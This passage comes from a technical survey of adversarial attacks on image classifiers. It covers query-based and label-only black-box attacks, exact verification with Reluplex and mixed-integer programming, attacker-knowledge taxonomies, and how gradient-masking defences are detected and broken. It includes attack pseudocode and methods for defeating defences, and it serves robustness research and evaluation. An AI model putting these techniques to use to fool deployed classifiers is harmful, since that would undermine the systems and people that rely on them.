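Twenty directions are very few for a real image. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to one another, so Q of them capture about Q/d of the gradient's squared length. For a CIFAR-10 image and Q = 20, that is 0.65%, and the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.08. A step along the estimate lowers a linear loss about 8% as much as a gradient step of the same ℓ2 length. The estimate also takes 40 queries, compared with 2 for the gradient, so the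 progress per query is about 250 times smaller.

Most improvements to these attacks reduce the number of dimensions, d, or make better guesses about the direction. The Bandits attack improves its guesses by reusing gradient information from earlier steps and assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, as Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*. Their own attack computes a 32-by-32 perturbation for ImageNet photographs and enlarges it, which cuts d from 150,528 to 3,072 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

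Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, learn a smaller search space from another model. They compute gradients on that model for unrelated images, train a network to compress them, and draw random directions only from the compressed space. They argue that an input gradient is always a combination of the gradients of the C logits, so it lies in a space of at most C dimensions. This is true at any one image, but the C gradients change between images and between steps, so the argument doesn't show that one fixed small space works for a whole attack. The measured improvement, described below for HopSkipJump, is better evidence for the method.

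### Random search: Square Attack

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues published in 2019, never estimates a gradient. It recolours a random square of the image and keeps the change if the loss improves. With L for the true class's logit (or log-probability) minus the highest wrong one, the untargeted ℓ∞ version runs as follows:

```
δ ← vertical stripes one pixel wide, each colour channel +ε or −ε at random
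repeat until the queries run out:
    s ← side length from a schedule that shrinks over time
    choose a random s × s square
    δ_new ← δ, with each channel in the square set to +ε or −ε at random
    clip x + δ_new to [0, 1]
    if L(x + δ_new) < L(x + δ): δ ← δ_new
    if the model misclassifies x + δ: return x + δ
return "no adversarial example found"
```

Every iteration uses one query. The squares start large so that early changes visibly affect the score, and they shrink as the attack refines the perturbation.

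The two-pixel classifier has only four such perturbations at a given budget. At ε = 0.08, they give these scores:

| Change to first pixel | Change to second pixel | Score |
|---|---|---|
| +0.08 | −0.08 | 1.06 |
| +0.08 | +0.08 | 0.58 |
| −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.42 |
| −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.06 |

An attack that starts with both pixels brightened has a score of 0.58. Darkening the second pixel raises the score to 1.06, so the attack rejects that change. Darkening the first pixel instead lowers the score to −0.06, and the attack succeeds.

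Restricting each pixel's change to +ε or −ε makes the search space much smaller. For a linear score, this loses nothing, because the best ℓ∞ perturbation changes every pixel that affects the score by the full budget. Squares help because convolutional networks process patches of neighbouring pixels. A uniform change to a patch can shift the outputs of many filters in the same direction, whereas the effects of scattered single-pixel changes tend to cancel.

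*RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended models, reports that Square Attack is 1.8 to 3 times more query-efficient than earlier methods on ImageNet. Because the attack never uses a gradient, a defence can't stop it by making gradients useless, which is one reason AutoAttack includes it. *RobustBlack* also warns that random search may be inefficient for targeted attacks. A random change is more likely to favour some wrong class than one particular wrong class.

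SimBA is an even simpler random search. Krone and colleagues describe it as picking a random direction from a fixed set of perpendicular ones, such as single pixel values, and adding it to or subtracting it from the image.

### Following the boundary with labels alone: HopSkipJump

If the model returns only a label, small changes to an ordinary image usually leave that label the same, so the attacker cannot tell which direction to search. Labels become informative at the decision boundary, where a tiny change can alter them. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the model already misclassifies, which may look nothing like the original, and move towards the original while staying on the wrong side of the boundary.

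HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in 2019, estimates the direction of the gradient from labels near the boundary. Its untargeted ℓ2 version runs as follows:

```
x' ← any image the model misclassifies
x' ← misclassified point next to the boundary between x and x',
     found by binary search
for t = 1, 2, ... until the queries run out:
    for j = 1 to 100√t:
        u_j ← random direction of length 1
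        s_j ← +1 if the model misclassifies x' + ν · u_j, −1 if not
    v ← average of (s_j − mean of all s) · u_j, rescaled to length 1
    η ← ‖x' − x‖₂ / √t
    halve η until the model misclassifies x' + η · v
    x' ← misclassified point next to the boundary between x and x' + η · v,
         found by binary search
return x'
```

The sum works like the NES estimate, except that each direction is weighted only by +1 or -1. Directions that lead into the wrong class get +1 and the others get -1, so the weighted average points away from the correct class.

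Suppose the attack on the two-pixel classifier starts at (0.5, 1), where the score is −1 and the label is B. Binary search towards the original image, (0.5, 0.5), reaches the boundary at about (0.5, 0.667), a perturbation of length 0.167. An accurate estimate of the direction there is (−0.8, 0.6). A step of 0.167 in that direction leads to (0.367, 0.767), well inside class B. A second binary search towards the original image ends at (0.45, 0.6), which shortens the perturbation to 0.112. Another round shortens it to 0.104, close to the true minimum of 0.1.

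The number of sampled directions grows with each round because the estimate must be more accurate as the attack nears the minimum. If the first round samples 100 directions, 10,000 queries allow fewer than 30 rounds.

Liu and colleagues noticeably improved HopSkipJump by restricting its search space. They attacked 100 ImageNet photographs per model, using only the predicted labels. Against a vision transformer, the median ℓ2 size of the untargeted perturbations fell from 1.63 to about 1.07, and the share of images that the attack failed to fool within a budget of 2 fell from 39% to about 20%. Against an EfficientNet, the median fell from 2.05 to between 1.30 and 1.49, depending on how they chose the important parts of the gradients. They also used a second model and thousands of other images, which plain HopSkipJump doesn't need.

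Other label-only attacks use the labels to compute a number they can minimise. The OPT attack describes a perturbation by its direction and measures how far it must go in that direction to change the label. This distance varies smoothly, so the attacker can minimise it by estimating gradients, but each measurement takes a whole binary search. Sign-OPT checks only whether a slightly different direction has a shorter distance to the boundary. This takes a single query, because the attacker can test the new direction at the old distance and see whether the label changes.

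### Evolutionary and feature-guided search

Evolutionary attacks keep a population of candidates and make new ones from the best. The one-pixel attack, which Su, Vargas and Sakurai published in 2017, represents each candidate as a pixel's two coordinates and three new colour values. It starts with 400 candidates and makes each new one by picking three existing candidates a, b and c at random and computing a + 0.5(b − c). The new candidate replaces its parent if the model gives the target class a higher probability. On CIFAR-10, changing one pixel could move about two thirds of the images into at least one wrong class. The distance constraint is an ℓ0 limit of one pixel, which may take any colour.

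Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) use the visible features of an image to guide the search. Their method finds distinctive points, such as corners, with a standard image-processing algorithm. It then treats the attack as a game in which one player selects a feature and the other decides how to change its pixels. A tree search simulates the game many times and concentrates on promising moves. With enough time, it converges on the smallest adversarial perturbation the game allows. For networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate, the method can also prove that no adversarial example exists, so it lies between sampling and enumeration.

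### Query counts and success rates

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), the largest comparison of black-box attacks, implemented 29 attacks that query the target and 30 that rely on transfer. It allowed 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, because most targeted attacks failed on every image at the lower limit. On ImageNet, perturbations were limited to 0.03 under ℓ∞ and 3 under ℓ2.

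The BlackboxBench leaderboard also has results for CIFAR-10, some of which are in the table below. They appear to be for targeted ℓ∞ attacks, since several averages exceed the limit for untargeted ones. MCG combines queries with information from a substitute model, and CISA is a label-only attack that adapts its sampling and step size.

| Attack | Output it uses | Mean queries, ResNet-50 | Median queries, ResNet-50 | Success, ResNet-50 | Success, adversarially trained model |
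|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores | 2,436 | 1,365 | 97.8% | 0% |
| Square Attack | scores | 605 | 389 | 100% | 11.2% |
| MCG with Square Attack | scores | 158 | 64 | 100% | 17.4% |
| HopSkipJump | labels | 3,890 | 3,209 | 88% | 20% |
| CISA | labels | 1,866 | 1,244 | 100% | 38% |

Square Attack needed about a quarter as many queries as NES, which is consistent with a few random directions capturing little of the gradient. The substitute model reduced the average number of queries by a further factor of almost four.

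In the last column, HopSkipJump and CISA, which use only labels, succeeded more often against the adversarially trained model than Square Attack, which uses scores. An attacker with scores can ignore them and run a label-only attack, so the extra information can't make the problem harder. The score-based attacks must have searched badly on this model. This may be because they start at the original image and can stall at a local optimum, whereas a label-only attack starts from an image that the model already assigns to the target class.

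Label-only attacks vary widely in the number of queries they need. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, states that those attacks need dozens of queries and label-only attacks need thousands, which is fair for HopSkipJump but too sweeping for label-only attacks in general. In the leaderboard's results for what appear to be untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump averaged 1,906 queries and succeeded on 91% of images, while Sign Flip, a label-only random search, averaged 203 and succeeded on all of them. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, where random search beat gradient estimation in untargeted ℓ∞ attacks with labels alone.

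A defence can change which of two attacks succeeds more often. One defence in the benchmark adds random noise to every input before classification. In the ℓ2 results, apparently for targeted attacks, this reduced Square Attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 91.8% to 36%, but reduced NES's only from 89.9% to 72.3%. Square Attack keeps or rejects each change by comparing two scores, so noise can easily make it keep a bad one. NES averages over many measurements, so much of the noise cancels.

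#### Newer results under the same limit

Krone and colleagues reran Square Attack and SimBA in 2026 to test their own attack, RIBA. For each image, RIBA trains a small network to predict the score of a perturbation, then uses the predictions to choose which perturbation to try next. All the attacks were untargeted and had a budget of 10,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, they attacked a ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using all 9,498 images that the model classified correctly.

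| Attack | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |

RIBA has two advantages in this comparison. Its settings were tuned on this model and dataset, while the other attacks ran with their published settings. The table also counts only queries, which leaves out the 160 updates RIBA makes to its own networks between one query and the next. An attacker who pays for each query may not mind these updates, but ranking the attacks by total computing time could give a different order.

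On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.05, SimBA's success rate fell to 84.8% against an Inception-v3 network and 80.4% against a vision transformer. Square Attack still succeeded on 99.6% of images against Inception-v3, using an average of 221 queries, while SimBA's average on the same network rose to 1,567.

Both benchmarks average the queries over successful attacks only, which can make a weak attack look efficient. Suppose one attack succeeds on 90 easy images with 100 queries each and on 10 hard ones with 5,000 each. Its average is 590. An attack that performs the same on the easy images but fails on the hard ones averages 100 and looks almost six times as efficient. Zheng and colleagues found that some images are hard for every attack, and that these tend to lie far from the decision boundary. Query counts therefore have to be read together with success rates, and are directly comparable only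 when those rates are nearly equal.

No benchmark yet compares gradient, optimisation and search attacks under the same query limit. Cinà and colleagues count queries carefully, but only for attacks that use gradients. BlackboxBench uses PGD only to produce perturbations on a substitute model. Krone and colleagues report that RIBA can match white-box attacks on an adversarially trained model, but they compare only a few methods, not all three families. A query limit doesn't apply to enumeration methods, because they work on the network's equations.

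### Searching a region completely

The most direct way to cover a region is to lay a grid over it and test every point. Take the two-pixel example with a grid of step 0.05, so that each pixel can be 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and so on. Nine grid points lie within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 from the original image, and the lowest score among them is 0.15, at (0.45, 0.55). The model labels all nine A. Within 0.10 there are 25 points, and two of them have label B:

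- (0.40, 0.55), with a score of −0.05
- (0.40, 0.60), with a score of −0.20

The smallest ℓ∞ change on the grid that flips the class is therefore 0.10, compared with about 0.071 without the grid. At a budget of 0.08, the grid search would report that no adversarial example exists, although (0.42, 0.58) is one.

A grid search can still prove something about the points between grid points if we know how fast the score can change. In this example, moving both pixels by up to r changes the score by at most 7r. Every point in the region of radius 0.05 lies within 0.025 of a grid point, so its score could be up to 0.175 lower than the score there. The lowest grid score is 0.15, so this bound is too weak to prove that the label stays the same. Halving the grid step reduces the possible drop to 0.0875, so every score in the region must be at least 0.0625, which proves that the whole region has label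 A.

The 256 brightness levels in image files already form a grid, and searching it completely would determine whether any image that can be saved is an adversarial example, but there are far too many images to check. If each pixel of a 784-pixel digit may stay the same or move one level up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ candidates, or about 10³⁷⁴.

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2017) made such a search more practical with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. Dreossi and colleagues summarise the method as discretising the neighbourhood of an image and searching it exhaustively, with no restriction on the network's activation functions. The attacker defines a region around the image and a family of small manipulations that step through it, and the solver looks for a sequence of manipulations that leads to another class. The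 search can also move into the network's later layers, where a few numbers may represent large changes in the image.

The method finds an adversarial example whenever one exists for the chosen region and manipulations. This guarantee extends to all the points between steps only if the steps are so small that the class can't change and change back within one step. In the two-pixel example, the bound on how fast the score changes ensures this.

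### Splitting each ReLU into two cases

An exact search without a grid is possible for many networks, those built from weighted sums and ReLU units. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and passes that input on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once we decide which units are active, the network becomes a linear formula, and the search for the nearest adversarial example under ℓ∞ becomes a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly.

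Adding one ReLU to the two-pixel classifier gives the score

r(x) = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 6 · max(0, x₂ − 0.55).

Brightening the second pixel now helps the attacker only up to 0.55. After that, the ReLU switches on and the score rises. The two cases are:

- Inactive, with x₂ at most 0.55: the score is 4x₁ − 3x₂.
- Active, with x₂ at least 0.55: the score is 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 3.3.

In both cases, the smallest ℓ∞ change that brings the score to 0 is 0.0875, at (0.4125, 0.55). Since there are no other cases, this is the exact minimum. (A tiny further change makes the label B.)

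FGSM moves both pixels by the same amount, so it overshoots the useful range of the second pixel and succeeds only with a budget above 0.20. Square Attack has the same problem because it also uses the full budget for every pixel. When PGD starts from the original image and takes steps of 0.02, the second pixel ends up alternating between 0.54 and 0.56, and the attack succeeds with any budget above 0.095, about 9% more than necessary.

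#### Reluplex

Reluplex, from a 2017 paper by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programs. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and at first ignores the link between them. The simplex method finds values that satisfy all the linear conditions. If some unit has, say, an input of −2 and an output of 1, Reluplex changes one of the two values to make them consistent with the ReLU and continues. It splits the problem into two cases, with the unit active or inactive, only if the same unit repeatedly needs correcting.

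Postponing the splits often avoids most of them. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Splitting all the ReLUs at the start would give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

#### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, also in 2017, used one such variable, a, for each ReLU that could be either active or inactive. If the input z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, four conditions fix the output y:

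- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

The second and fourth conditions force y = z when a = 1, and the first and third force y = 0 when a = 0. The solver minimises the size of the perturbation subject to these conditions and the requirement that a wrong class has a logit at least as high as that of the true class.

To avoid trying every combination, the solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem easy to solve, but it also allows outputs that the network cannot produce. For example, when l = −1, u = 1 and z = 0, the true output is 0, but setting a to 0.5 permits any output up to 0.5. If even this relaxed problem has no adversarial example smaller than the best one so far, the solver can discard the whole group of cases. Otherwise it picks one of the variables and examines the cases where it is 0 and where it is 1 separately.

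Tight limits on z matter because a unit whose input can't change sign needs no split. In the example with one ReLU, a budget of 0.05 keeps the second pixel at or below 0.55, so the unit stays inactive and there is only one case, while a budget of 0.09 leaves two. Tjeng and colleagues tightened these limits before solving and could verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, most of which never needed a split.

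Dreossi and colleagues describe a method by Dutta and others that alternates between local gradient search and mixed-integer programming. The gradient search quickly finds a good candidate, and the mixed-integer program then searches the rest of the region for a better one.

#### Why the cost grows so fast

Each unit that could be in either of two states can double the number of cases, so k such units give up to 2ᵏ cases. Larger networks have more units, and larger budgets let more of them take either state. Discarding groups of cases shortens the search by an amount that depends on the network and the image.

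Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input with a given property is NP-complete. The property can be that a nearby image gets the wrong label. The proof uses the fact that ReLUs can imitate logic. If three inputs are each 0 or 1, then

1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when all are 0, so it computes "x₁ or x₂ or x₃". A network can combine many such clauses, and finding an input that satisfies them all is the problem 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A method that always found adversarial examples in polynomial time would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and nobody knows whether that is possible. The result concerns the worst case. It doesn't prove that the time must grow exponentially, and many particular networks are much easier.

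An exact solver that finishes returns the true minimum for the network as a mathematical formula, up to the solver's numerical tolerance. A solver that runs out of time still gives a lower bound.

### How close heuristic attacks come to the exact minimum

With an exact solver, we can measure how close other attacks come to the smallest adversarial perturbation. In 2017, Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill used Reluplex to find this minimum for a handwritten-digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. They targeted all nine wrong classes for each of ten images, then compared the exact distances with those found by the Carlini–Wagner attack.

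Where Reluplex finished, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations were on average within about 12% of the exact minimum under ℓ∞ and about 6% under ℓ1. In many cases, though, the attack stopped at a local minimum, and the exact minimum was 30% or 40% smaller. When Carlini and colleagues started the attack slightly closer to the exact solution, it found that solution. The failure therefore came from the starting point, which is a good reason to use restarts.

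The same comparison found that adversarial training, a defence, increased the exact minimum distance on this network by a factor of 4.2. An attack alone couldn't have shown this, because a larger distance might only have meant that the attack had become worse at finding nearby adversarial examples.

Tjeng and colleagues compared success rates at fixed budgets on 10,000 handwritten digits. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, PGD raised one network's error rate to about 4.1%, while the exact worst-case rate was about 4.4%. At a budget of 0.4, on a network trained for that budget, PGD reached about 39% and the exact rate was about 49%. The larger region probably has more places for PGD to get stuck, but the networks also differed, so the budget may not explain all of the wider gap. Both networks were trained to be easy to verify, and PGD may behave differently on ordinary ones.

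A pool of attacks comes closer to the smallest adversarial perturbation than a single attack does. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023), Marro and Lombardi ran several attacks on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and kept the smallest perturbation found for each image. On average, this perturbation was about 2% to 5% larger than the exact minimum. Different attacks get stuck on different images, so one often finds a smaller perturbation where another stopped too early.

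All three studies used networks far smaller than a ResNet-50, and exact solvers finish most easily when few ReLUs are undecided, so the gaps may differ on large networks.

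## What each attack assumes about the model and the attacker

Every attack requires the attacker to have some information and the model to behave in a way that makes that information useful. An exact solver, for example, needs the network's weights and a network built from units it can handle, such as ReLUs. If either requirement is not met, an attack can fail on a model that is easy to fool by other means.

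| Attack | What the attacker needs | What must be true of the model |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one gradient | the loss is nearly linear across the whole budget |
| BIM, PGD, APGD | a gradient at every step | gradients lead to a high loss, not a poor local maximum |
| L-BFGS, Carlini–Wagner | a gradient at every step | one weighting of distance against penalty works for a whole run |
| DeepFool, FAB | gradients of the logits | the boundary is nearly flat close to the current image |
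| DDN, FMN, APGD-min | a gradient at every step | gradients stay useful on both sides of the boundary |
| ZOO, NES | scores | scores change smoothly and measurably with small changes to the image |
| Square Attack | scores | a better score brings the image closer to an error |
| HopSkipJump | labels and a misclassified starting image | labels are stable and the boundary is smooth |
| Transfer attacks | a substitute model, or data to train one | the two models' gradients point in similar directions |
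| Reluplex, mixed-integer programming | all the weights | the network is piecewise linear, with few undecided units |

### Ordering what an attacker knows

"White-box" and "black-box" are too coarse to describe the middle column. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), which systematises research on attackers' knowledge, represents each piece of knowledge as an oracle, a machine that answers the attacker's queries. One oracle returns the weights, and another returns the scores for any image. Oracles can have memory, so a score oracle can track the number of queries remaining. The formalism can therefore include the query limit, which the three-constraint definition left out.

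One oracle dominates another if an efficient algorithm can compute the second's answers from the first's. Weights dominate scores because anyone who has the network can run it, and scores dominate labels because the label is the class with the highest score. Knowing the exact architecture dominates having a list of candidates that includes it. Scores and architecture don't dominate each other, because neither can be computed from the other. Fenaux and Kerschbaum draw this partial order as a Hasse diagram, in which lines lead down from each kind of information to those it directly dominates.

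They draw four such diagrams:

- Model: weights, architecture, scores and labels.
- Data: the training set, other samples from the same distribution, and unrelated samples.
- Training: anything from a single fact, such as the loss function, to the whole procedure.
- Defence: anything from a list of possible defences to full details of the one in use.

Domination guarantees only that the better-informed attacker could do at least as well as the other. To study how much the extra information helps in practice, Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected 83 papers published since 2022 and compared the results reported in the most relevant ones. On undefended ImageNet models, an attack that used only labels succeeded on 99.5% of images, one that used scores on 98.5%, and white-box attacks on 96% to 100%. Transfer attacks succeeded on 19% to 93%. On undefended CIFAR-10 models, the best transfer attack reached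 92.6%, about 7 points below the best white-box attack. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer may be easier than people thought if the attacker has the training data and knows how the defender trained the model. They add that papers on transfer often assume this knowledge without stating it.

The comparison can't support fine distinctions. The best transfer attack on ImageNet had an ℓ∞ budget of 10/256, another attack could completely rewrite 1,024 pixels, and a third paper didn't state its budget. Some papers also omitted the model's accuracy on unaltered images, so Fenaux and Kerschbaum borrowed figures from other papers. They needed these figures because their success rate counts images that the model already misclassified. Their alternative score is the squared error rate under attack minus the squared error rate without it. An attack that raises the error from 10% to 60% scores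 0.36 − 0.01 = 0.35.

The evidence that attacks transfer is much weaker for defended models. The transfer attack AEG produced an average error of 42.5% on five defended CIFAR-10 models, close to the 42.1% and 41.7% that two white-box attacks produced on a different and probably harder set of models. (The paper gives AEG's average as 47.52%, but the five figures behind it average 42.52%.) On the one model in AEG's set trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, AEG raised the error only from 12.9% to 21.6%. On ImageNet, *RobustBlack* found that even an attack built using a defended substitute succeeded at most 12.5% of the time against the strongest defence.

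How an attack uses information about the model can matter more than the information itself. Two of the surveyed attacks had access to the weights of the same defended CIFAR-10 model. One raised the model's error from 15% to 47%, while the other raised it only to 21%.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Most attacks in the table need gradients that lead towards an error. A defence can remove those gradients without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking.

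Suppose a defender of the two-pixel classifier rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score g = 4x₁ − 3x₂. The score is now constant except where the rounding jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD started at (0.5, 0.5) never moves, and the classifier appears perfectly robust at any budget. Yet the image (0.449, 0.551) rounds to (0.4, 0.6), where the score is −0.2. Its ℓ∞ distance from the original is only 0.051, whereas fooling the undefended classifier took 0.071, so the defence has made the model easier to fool even though PGD finds no adversarial example.

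Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design. They describe three kinds and a remedy for each:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as with rounding. The attack computes the output with the real defence but computes the gradient as though a smooth approximation had replaced it. In the example, pretending that rounding changes nothing restores the gradient (4, −3), and the attack succeeds at any budget above 0.05. The method's name is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).
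- Stochastic gradients vary because the defence is random. The attack averages many of them, as the attack behind the 3D-printed turtle did. This is Expectation over Transformation (EOT).
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long computation on the image before classifying it. The attack searches over a different variable, chosen so that it can skip that computation.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) introduced a measure of this problem. A model's obscurity to an attack is its loss under the worst allowed perturbation minus its loss under the perturbation the attack finds. Nobody can compute the first term exactly for a large network, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on the obscurity. For several defences, Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates the gradient from scores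 along random directions, much as NES does.

The table compares accuracy under the original evaluations' attacks, or repetitions of them, with accuracy under the new attacks. The budgets are about 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they are 2 levels for Uesato and colleagues and about 8 for Athalye and colleagues.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
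| Thermometer encoding (replaces each pixel with a row of 0s and 1s) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards more typical ones) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | below 10% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
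| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | 1% | Uesato and colleagues |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Denoising network | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Six of these failed completely, while the seventh, Defense-GAN, still classified 55% of handwritten digits correctly. The two that didn't obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy to 30%. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against a weak attack, which left the model unprepared for a stronger one.

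The denoising network failed for a different reason. The original evaluation computed perturbations on the classifier without the denoiser and then tested them on the defended model, so the 75% measured how poorly those perturbations transferred. The denoiser is fully differentiable, and ordinary PGD reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero.

Masking can also appear by accident. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that keeps a model's outputs similar on original and altered images. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that it sometimes produces masked gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that classifiers of marks on paper ballots had zero gradients because their extreme confidence caused the rounding errors described earlier for cross-entropy.

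### Checking one attack against another

A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack is always at least as strong as the best black-box attack. If a search attack fools a model on an image where PGD fails, with the same norm and budget, PGD has missed an adversarial example. In the rounding example with a budget of 0.08, PGD finds nothing when it starts from the original image. Square Attack succeeds as soon as it tries darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. ZOO's finite differences fail if they move a pixel by only 0.01, because the rounded values stay the same. A search attack therefore has to take steps large enough to change the rounded values.

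Athalye and colleagues list this disagreement as one of five warning signs:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks don't.
- A larger budget doesn't increase success.

The rounding defence shows four of the five. Even random sampling works against it, because about one in 28 random points within the budget of 0.08 has label B. On a model with thermometer encoding and adversarial training, perturbations transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, whereas the original white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

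Uesato and colleagues used the same check to support a defence. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. Comparing results image by image is better than comparing the two accuracies, because an attack that is weaker overall can still succeed on images where the stronger one fails. The check also has to account for how many steps or queries each attack uses. If Square Attack with 10,000 queries beats PGD with 10 steps, PGD may just have needed more steps.

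Recent papers rely on this reasoning, but often to argue against gradient masking, for which it provides weaker evidence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) cites its defence's accuracy being highest under Square Attack as a point in the defence's favour. *Fluently Lying* (2026), which studies an object detector, argues against obfuscation because transfer attacks have almost no effect while white-box attacks work. Both results are consistent with informative gradients, but also with partly masked gradients and a search or transfer attack too weak to reveal the masking.

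A search attack relies on informative scores, so it can fail when a defence distorts them. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence that deliberately shifts the direction an attacker infers from the scores. Averaging more queries removes random noise but not this constant bias. A weak result from Square Attack against such a defence is therefore not evidence that the gradients are sound.

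Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that a defence that adds random noise inside the network passes all five tests but still masks its gradients. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them with a budget of 4/255. Under ordinary PGD, accuracy was 50.9% without the noise and 60.4% with one version of the noise. When PGD averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 42.6%, below that of the network without noise. Popovic and colleagues recommend always including an attack with averaged gradients, though they don't claim that this catches every case.

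Another direct test is to replace the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses images with a neural network called Hyperprior. The attack did about as well with noise as with the real gradient, so the real gradient gave the attack almost no useful information.

### Indicators of a failed attack

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) look for signs of failure in the gradient attack itself, without running a search attack. They define six failures, each with a measurable indicator and a remedy. The last column gives accuracy on a defence where the failure occurred, before and after repairing the attack. Some of these evaluations had several failures, so the change in accuracy doesn't always come from one remedy.

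| Failure | Sign | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing gradient | the gradient is zero or causes an error | BPDA, or logits in place of probabilities | defensive distillation, 95% to 1% |
| Noisy gradient | the loss varies by at least 10% on average among 100 points within ℓ2 distance 0.001 | average over random changes | random input transformations, 32% to 0% |
| Discarded success | the last image isn't adversarial but an earlier one was | return the best image | k-winners-take-all, 67% to 9% |
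| Stopping too early | the last 10 steps contribute at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | more steps or larger ones | diverse ensemble, 48% to 0% |
| Ignoring the defence | the image fools the substitute but not the target | include the whole defence in the attack | JPEG compression, 74% to 1% |
| Stuck in a flat region | the attack fails even with an unlimited budget | change the loss | a classifier that can reject inputs, 75% to 3% |

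The mistake can be as simple as running too few steps. The diverse ensemble's inventors tested it with 10 steps of PGD, and 100 steps reduced its accuracy to zero. APGD also reduced the accuracy to zero without any repair, because it adjusts its own step size. APGD was less effective against k-winners-take-all, a network with a very irregular loss. It left 28% of images correctly classified with DLR and 35% with cross-entropy, while the repaired attack, which averaged its gradients, left 9%. Each accuracy was measured on only 100 images.

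Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six published robust models. The last indicator was triggered for all six, and they conclude that these evaluations are unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong for most of them. On five of the models, the unlimited attack failed on two to five of the ten images tested. This proves that the attack can get stuck far from the original image, but it doesn't show whether the attack also missed adversarial examples within 8/255. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a better attack can still succeed against a model when no indicator is triggered.

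RobustBench uses a simpler check, which flags a model if Square Attack lowers its accuracy more than the gradient attacks do. Pintor and colleagues point out that this can miss flawed evaluations, because search attacks often struggle too. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) used the six indicators to check PGD on networks of different sizes, then ran AutoAttack to test the networks against a wider variety of attacks.

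Researchers have since found cases that the older categories don't cover well. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews work on imbalanced gradients, where one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than the others and pulls the attack in a poor direction. An attack that handles the terms separately beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The review also covers defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The reported robustness of these defences fell sharply once attackers computed the gradient correctly and sampled the defence's randomness often enough. Talluri's own software screens for masking before running attacks that need a lot of computation, and was right in 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure doesn't measure how many masked models it failed to flag.

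### Attacking one model through another

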